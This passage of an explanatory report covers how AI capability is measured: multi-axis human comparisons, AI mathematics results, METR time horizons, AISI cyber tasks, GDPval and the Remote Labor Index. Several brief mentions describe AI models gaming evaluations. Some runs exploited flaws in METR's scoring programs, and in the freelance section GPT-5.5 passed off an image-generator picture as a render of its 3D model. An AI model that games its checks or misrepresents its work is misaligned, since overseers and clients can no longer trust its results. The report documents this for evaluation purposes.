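| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT) | Probably above average people, around skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry (WMDP) | Above every human tier |
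| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because nobody has run the tests on recent models |

A single scale would have hidden the gap between the first two rows. The four-axis model also predicted each score from the rest of the data far better than a single-axis model did. Its log-likelihood, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, was about 1,000 higher, with a standard error of 33. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had already found a second dimension, "Claudiness", among AI models alone. Adding people strengthens the case for several dimensions, because people's strengths differ from the models' much more than the strengths of different developers' models differ from each other.

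The positions of the human tiers are much less certain than the table suggests. The Lab had only 6% of the possible scores, so it had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. With so little data, different runs of the calculation found different sets of axes, so the Lab added two assumptions. It required a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist in every skill, and a committee to be at least as good as its members. It also added a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the one before.

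With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same axes. Predictions also improved, but the gain came with the assumption about model families. The assumption that experts outrank generalists made no measurable difference to predictive accuracy on its own. It is sensible, but the Lab built it into the model, so the results are not evidence for it.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did. In these four runs, AI was close to passing every human tier on agentic tasks but was still worse than average people at puzzles. The two groups of runs fit the scores equally well. The table above and the Lab's main projections of when AI will pass the remaining tiers follow the majority. More human scores on agentic tasks would be the best way to find out which group is right.

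### Why the science axis says little about science

Science was the only axis on which all ten runs placed people in nearly the same position. The best models scored 81% on WMDP's chemistry questions and 88% on its biology questions, while people with a PhD in the relevant field scored 43% and 61%. But the Lab warns that these scores show broad recall across a field more than an ability to do research.

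Chemistry is a collection of specialities, so the example of the ten specialists also applies within it. Suppose a chemist answers 90% of questions correctly in familiar areas, which make up 28% of the test, and guesses among four options on the rest. That chemist would score 43% overall. An AI that scored 81% in every area would have a much higher total than each such chemist but a lower score in that chemist's own speciality. The published averages don't show whether this happens, because they aren't broken down by speciality.

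The Lab also found that every model since 2023 ranked above the human tiers on this axis. In 2023 the best models scored well below specialists on GPQA, and no one would have called them better scientists than PhD holders. So ranking above experts on this axis can't mean being a better scientist.

The warning fits WMDP and GPQA better than it fits FrontierMath, which is on the same axis. A model can't solve a hard new mathematics problem by remembering the answer. Claims about AI's depth are also easiest to check in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not, whatever its source.

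### Mathematics in 2026

Not long ago, mathematics seemed to confirm that AI was broad and shallow. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people mocked models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. By mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still treated an Olympiad gold as a good baseline for what AI could solve, though he mentioned that AI had also helped with a few open problems. Todd's essay listed original research among the areas where models remained weaker than experts.

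On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. They judge at least three to be of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan, and that computing is worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

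djbinder then ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, AI and people working with it had resolved 32 within six months, by early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and it corresponds to about 70 times the average pace of those years. The previous record for a single year was four.

The figures don't support the suspicion that AI was merely using a computer's speed to search for counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

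### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It limits how large the error can be in a simple formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. Below one million, for example, the formula gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498.

It does so through the zeta function, which encodes the primes:

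ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum is finite for values of s above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these are easy to find (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of those other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and if they all have a real part of 1/2, no ripple grows faster than the others. The error in the estimated number of primes up to x is then at most about √x × ln x / (8π), which is 550 when x is one million, compared with an actual error of 130.

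On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he released the proof without a conventional paper, only as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows logically from earlier ones. The next day, Lean's community of users and developers declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

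People can trust such a proof without following it. They need to check that Lean works and that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checks the rest. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans.

The proof settles a question the best number theorists had failed to answer for 167 years, so AI has taken part in work in number theory deeper than any specialist had managed alone. It is harder to determine how much of that depth came from Claude. Alpöge is a serious number theorist, and without a record of who contributed which ideas, the result has to be credited to both. OpenAI's 372 results are better evidence of AI's own depth, because the company posed the problems and its model worked on them.

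### How breadth can produce depth

One of OpenAI's results suggests how a broad system could outdo specialists in their own fields. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite technique replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding the technique in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which "could not be farther apart".

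Sauer remarks that mathematicians tend to have a few such tricks each and apply them repeatedly. A model that has learned thousands of people's tricks can try each one on problems the trick's inventor never looked at. In the example of the ten specialists, the AI had an advantage over any one specialist on a problem that needed two fields at once. If many open problems are of this kind, some of what looks like greater depth is breadth that no individual could acquire. Sauer's case is a single example, but it fits the spread of results across most of mathematics.

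Breadth also increases the number of results, because a model can attempt far more problems than a specialist can. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to a success rate of 9%, or 6% if only complete solutions count. A mathematician who spent years on each problem could attempt only a handful in a career, and would probably solve none at that rate. Whether AI is deeper than specialists again depends on the rule used to compare them. It is deeper if judged by its best results, but it failed on the average problem from this list, as specialists had.

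The list favours the AI because it contains only problems that people have failed to solve, so human specialists score 0% by definition. This is a stronger form of the selection effect in GPQA Diamond. A fair measure of relative depth would also include recent problems that people have solved and the AI has not seen. djbinder's comparison of rates partly avoids this bias, since mathematicians in earlier years also faced open problems and resolved far fewer of them.

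### Theorems and understanding

Some mathematicians would say that proofs are only part of a specialist's depth. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who saw "clarity and understanding" as the product of mathematics and theorems as a means to them. The theorem Bessis ranks as his second best takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. On this view, depth is largely the ability to find the concepts that make a problem easy, which a count of solved problems doesn't measure.

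A 17-million-line proof that no one can read gives no one Thurston's kind of understanding, at least until someone explains it. Other results contain new ideas that people can recognise, and Sauer called the two solutions that used his technique "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do many new things with those ideas, some of practical value. The objection is therefore a reason to distinguish two kinds of depth. AI has shown that it can settle questions at the highest level, but there is less evidence so far that it can build theories that people can use.

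### Depth in other fields

These results refute the claim that an AI trained on everything must be shallow everywhere. They don't show that the same models are deeper than specialists in medicine, law or laboratory science, because mathematics suits AI in several ways. Its problems are stated exactly, nearly all its knowledge is written down, and a computer can check an answer in full. A model can make a thousand wrong attempts and lose only computing time, as long as it finds one proof that passes the check.

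Trying a thousand chemical reactions takes materials and months of work, and much of what good experimenters know has never been written down. A lawyer may learn only years later whether a contract was sound. In such fields, a 9% success rate would be useless unless someone could pick out the successes, which often takes a specialist. The best candidates for AI to show specialist depth next are therefore problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as faster algorithms, flaws in security software, or molecules that a laboratory can test in bulk, though testing molecules costs more.

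The Lab's profile from August 2026 supports this. In the summer before the mathematical breakthroughs, the best models were above every human tier on scientific questions but only about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks. In a field whose answers no program can check, a claim that AI outperforms the specialists needs evidence from that field, which specialists usually have to judge.

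## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Working time is easier for most people to picture than a score on a capability index, because they have a sense of how much a skilled colleague gets done in two hours. One of the best-known measures of AI progress is based on working time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. That length is the system's 50% time horizon.

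### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks whether each solution is correct. The shortest take a person about a second. Speeding up a Python program by moving work to a graphics processor takes a specialist about eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

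METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. For example, times of one and four hours have a geometric mean of √(1 × 4) = 2 hours and an ordinary average of 2.5. When too few people succeeded at a task, or nobody tried it, METR uses an expert's estimate of the time.

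Each AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the scores. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the one behind capability scores, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

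METR finds the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. Sixteen variants of one task therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation many times on random samples of the families, tasks and attempts.

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

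t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the bracket is 1/4. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them, 10.7, implies a β of about 0.58. The curve then gives Opus 4.5 a 95% chance of success on a two-minute task, 71% on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 30% on a 20-hour task. Because success declines so gradually, a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours can still fail many one-hour tasks.

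### From two seconds to 16 hours

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with one of 228, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

The table combines METR's January figures with later ones for two Claude models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-2 figure comes from the original task set, as *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports.

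| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
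| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 predate March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake that had made its curves slightly too flat. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Sixteen hours is 28,800 times as long as two seconds. That is almost 15 doublings in a little over seven years, or about one every six months. METR's fit for 2019 to 2025 gives a doubling time of 196 days. Growth has been faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on the task set. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days with the original tasks and 89 days with the new ones.

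The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on which tasks METR included, though the acceleration appears with both sets.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

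Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires enough failed tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on its few failures and the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

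METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that counting a model's failures as successes can lower its estimated time horizon. The researcher changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, a few careless failures on very easy tasks pull down the left end of the curve and flatten it, so it crosses 50% further to the right. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

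A few tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the curve does. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because of a few machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5 had always failed one of these, and Opus 4.6 always solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise from a small sample.

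The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors this large tend to exaggerate the lengths of the longest tasks, since some rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them. A rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

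By June 2026, METR could not produce a robust time horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert discusses this case under the heading of cheating. Later models are even more capable, so the 1.1 task set can set a lower limit on their time horizons but can't rank them.

### Why the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons

An error in the human times affects the trend less than it affects any single horizon. If METR's professionals were slow and every task really took half as long as recorded, every horizon would also be half as long. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move down by one doubling, but its slope would stay the same.

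*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in human times when calculating the time horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would raise the horizons by 28–47%. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

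The trend is more vulnerable to errors that differ between short and long tasks. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. If the times for short tasks are right but the long tasks actually take half as long as METR thinks, one of those doublings disappears and the doubling time becomes 5.2 months. Such an error is plausible because most of the times for long tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short relative to the others. The public data can't be used to check this.

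In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors has "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. The author stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The horizons in the series range from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two in one of them barely changes the slope.

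### Whether ten times longer is equally harder

Working time is a ratio scale, so the objection that a capability score has arbitrary units doesn't apply to it. But to fit its curve, METR assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from three minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to five hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

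The two statisticians, at the University of California, Berkeley, give each task a hidden difficulty θ. The chance p that a system succeeds is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here α is the system's ability and β is a slope that all systems share. The difficulty has three parts:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + individual effect

The function f converts human time into average difficulty for AI. The family effect accounts for groups of related tasks that are harder or easier than other tasks of the same length, and the individual effect does the same for single tasks. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead let f be a smooth curve that never falls, and they use the same curve for all systems. METR had also tried curves, but it fitted a separate one to each system and got no improvement, probably because each system has too few results to determine its own curve.

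The statistical model also accounts for the similarity between a system's repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, a system would be expected to pass all or fail all of its attempts on about 60% of tasks, but this happens on 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for AI. Suppose a model completes 50% of three-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks. A small improvement, of about five percentage points at every task length, would move its 50% horizon from three minutes to 30. Getting from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement, although both steps look the same size on METR's chart. GPT-4 and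 several models after it had horizons in the flat range, so tenfold differences between their horizons are weak evidence of differences in ability.

To test their approach, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups. They hid one group at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the hidden tasks. They scored the predictions with four measures. One was the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. They also weighted the tasks in three ways, giving 12 comparisons. Their approach had the better average on all 12, even against an improved form of METR's method in which all systems share one slope.

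The gain comes mainly from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the new method barely changes the recent end of the chart. The difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero for most individual systems, and the evidence is clear only when all 26 are combined.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The calculation does not use release dates, so the growth can't be an artefact of it. They also find that human time predicts AI difficulty well over the whole task set and is weak in only one range. After rescaling, the abilities α almost matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how capable the systems are at these tasks, but its labels in minutes need adjusting, at least between two and 30 minutes.

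They assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate, so their results don't address doubts about either. They also warn that difficulty may again stop rising in a straight line for tasks longer than the current ones. If difficulty stayed flat between one-day and one-week tasks, for example, a modest gain in ability would make the horizon jump. This makes projections of future horizons more uncertain.

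### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the size of a task by how long it takes a person. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI can work unattended, but the AI usually finishes several times faster than the person did. A model with a two-hour horizon might complete a two-hour task in 20 minutes, or run all day without producing anything useful.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who gives such a model the same kind of job every week may therefore see it succeed almost every time or almost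 never.

METR also wants the parts of its long tasks to depend on one another, as when each repair to a complex system reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

METR times people who have never seen the project before, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years might finish the task in a fraction of that time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that engineer's day. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and no colleagues involved. They count as solved when a program accepts the result, which for software is easier than satisfying the people who maintain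 it.

A model that succeeds half the time is of little use when mistakes are expensive and hard to spot. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon. It would need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If errors in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

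The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear when the horizon is months or years long. Most projects of that length need several people, so a "three-year horizon" could mean that an AI can do a three-year project either with regular feedback from a manager or entirely alone. METR's present tasks give no way to choose between these meanings, because none of them involves a conversation with a person.

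### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's method works with any tasks for which people's times are known, but the results vary widely between kinds of task. The note on limitations reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

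Even within computing, the estimated length of task a model can do depends on which tasks are used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 24 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about four. The rate of progress is fairly similar, with a doubling time of 4.8 months that is close to METR's recent estimates.

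In some domains the method doesn't work because human time hardly predicts AI success. METR found a low correlation for questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. On another set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success. A 50% horizon for such tasks would mean little, since the model would do about as well on tasks ten times longer.

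Cybersecurity is the best-documented second example. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in isolated systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses estimates for the rest. It prefers the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

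AISI deliberately keeps the limit low because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. The limit also keeps conditions the same for every model, which makes the trend easier to compare than the level. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For software tasks since late 2024, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, also at 80% reliability.

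Two models then far exceeded AISI's trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, because its longest task takes 12 hours, which is too short to show where they would begin to fail.

AISI's simulated attacks on whole company networks suggest that the improvement was real. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the version AISI tested earlier. It also completed a second attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a chart label of "Claude Mythos Preview" may not make clear which one was measured.

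### Work that a program cannot score

Tasks with automatic scoring may overstate AI capability, because developers can train models on any such task by having a program reward each success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons from benchmarks with results on work that staff at OpenAI and Google gave their companies' own models. For September 2026, Naam puts the benchmark-based 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about nine minutes).

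The size of that gap is doubtful. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, not from METR's own measurements, and it is well beyond the range METR considers reliable. It also describes the best models available, which the staff were not necessarily using. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still large. OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The gap is about as large as the one METR found between software and visual computer use, so a difference of this size between kinds of work is not unusual.

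METR has since widened its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results on abilities that could speed up AI research and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Progress on tasks with checkable answers has continued to be exponential.

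On the open-ended tasks, however, METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are improving at test design. METR rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. These ratings come from experts reading the finished work and can't be converted into hours of human working time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

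## Comparing finished work with that of professionals

Most paid work has no answer key. A marketing plan or a floor plan has to satisfy whoever ordered it, and a program can't check whether it does. To measure AI on such work, researchers use a professional's work, rather than a human test score, as the baseline. They give the same assignment to an AI and a professional, and experts compare the two results without knowing who made which.

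OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It covers 44 occupations, including film editors, social workers and real estate brokers. They come from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP, and are the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often some reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or slide deck that the professional produced. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

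For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled results from the professional and AI models. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The judging was not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 reached 39% and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model matched or beat the professionals about 74% of the time.

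Opus 4.1's win rate varied widely by file type. It was 48% on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5 led on plain text with 22%. Opus 4.1 was strongest at visual presentation, so good layout may have helped it win. But the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and may have been harder.

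### What a 50% win-or-tie rate means

An AI with a win-or-tie rate of 50% is usually still behind the professionals, because the rate counts ties in the AI's favor. For example, if judges prefer the AI's work in 30 of 100 comparisons, prefer the professional's in 50 and call 20 ties, the AI's win-or-tie rate is 50%. If the work were equally good, the AI would win as often as it lost. Epoch AI charts the win rate by default and offers the win-or-tie rate as a separate option.

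The judges also disagree with one another. Two experts who compared the same pair of results agreed 71% of the time. If each independently picks the better result with probability r, and there are no ties, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². This equals 71% when r is about 82%, so an AI whose work was always worse would still win 18% of the time. GPT-4o scored less than that, which suggests that judges make fewer mistakes when one result is clearly worse. Such mistakes move a model's score towards 50%, raising it if the model is worse than the professionals and lowering it if the model is better.

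A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 results that had lost to the professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases these experts thought GPT-5's work was better. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic results, about 3% of the total, included mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

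GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its results, or one in 55, would have been catastrophic in real use. The average task is worth $361 of a professional's time. An employer who used GPT-5's work unchecked would lose the entire saving if the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. Professionals make dangerous mistakes too, but nobody rated their work this way, so there is no human rate to compare with the 1.8%.

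Checking the work prevents some of these disasters but uses up much of the time saved. Suppose a professional reviews the AI's result and redoes the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time the review takes, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the professional needs for the whole task. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 and H was 404, so T is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way made the professional only 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

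With these times, a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. A model with a 74% win rate would make the professional 1.8 times as fast, and one that always won would make them only 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still have to review its work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that reviewers would get faster with practice, and that the formula leaves out the time companies spend reviewing work by people.

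### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on complete freelance projects. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. After filtering, they had 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

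Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, an AI agent from a start-up, had the highest rate in the first round, at 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' public ranking, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals, but with that many projects Fable 5's 95% interval would be about 11% to 20%. Fable 5 already has successors, so the best current models can probably do more.

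Part of the sixfold increase comes from better testing conditions. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50 for most models and to $150 for Fable 5, which is not far below the median price of hiring a person. The AI also gets up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticises drafts until it approves one or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved the results, but it did not separate the effect of the new set-up from that of the new models.

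Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but this is weak evidence that the evaluators can recognise good work, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. This limitation will matter more as AI produces more good work.

Replacing the human evaluators with an AI would make the evaluation less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It built a crude model and made the attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A judge has to inspect the 3D file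 to notice this, and AI systems are still poor at operating 3D software.

### Why the two tests disagree

In 2025 tests, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on 39% of GDPval comparisons but only 1.7% of freelance projects. The automation rate for the freelance projects, like the GDPval score, counts wins and ties against a professional's work, so a stricter pass mark can't explain much of this difference.

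Project length is a more plausible explanation. If a project had five independent parts and an AI matched the professional on each part 48% of the time, it would match the whole project only 2.5% of the time. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer. But on the freelance projects, the success rates of the newer models stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that it could not calculate a time horizon. Current models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some that take people hours, such as coding, within minutes.

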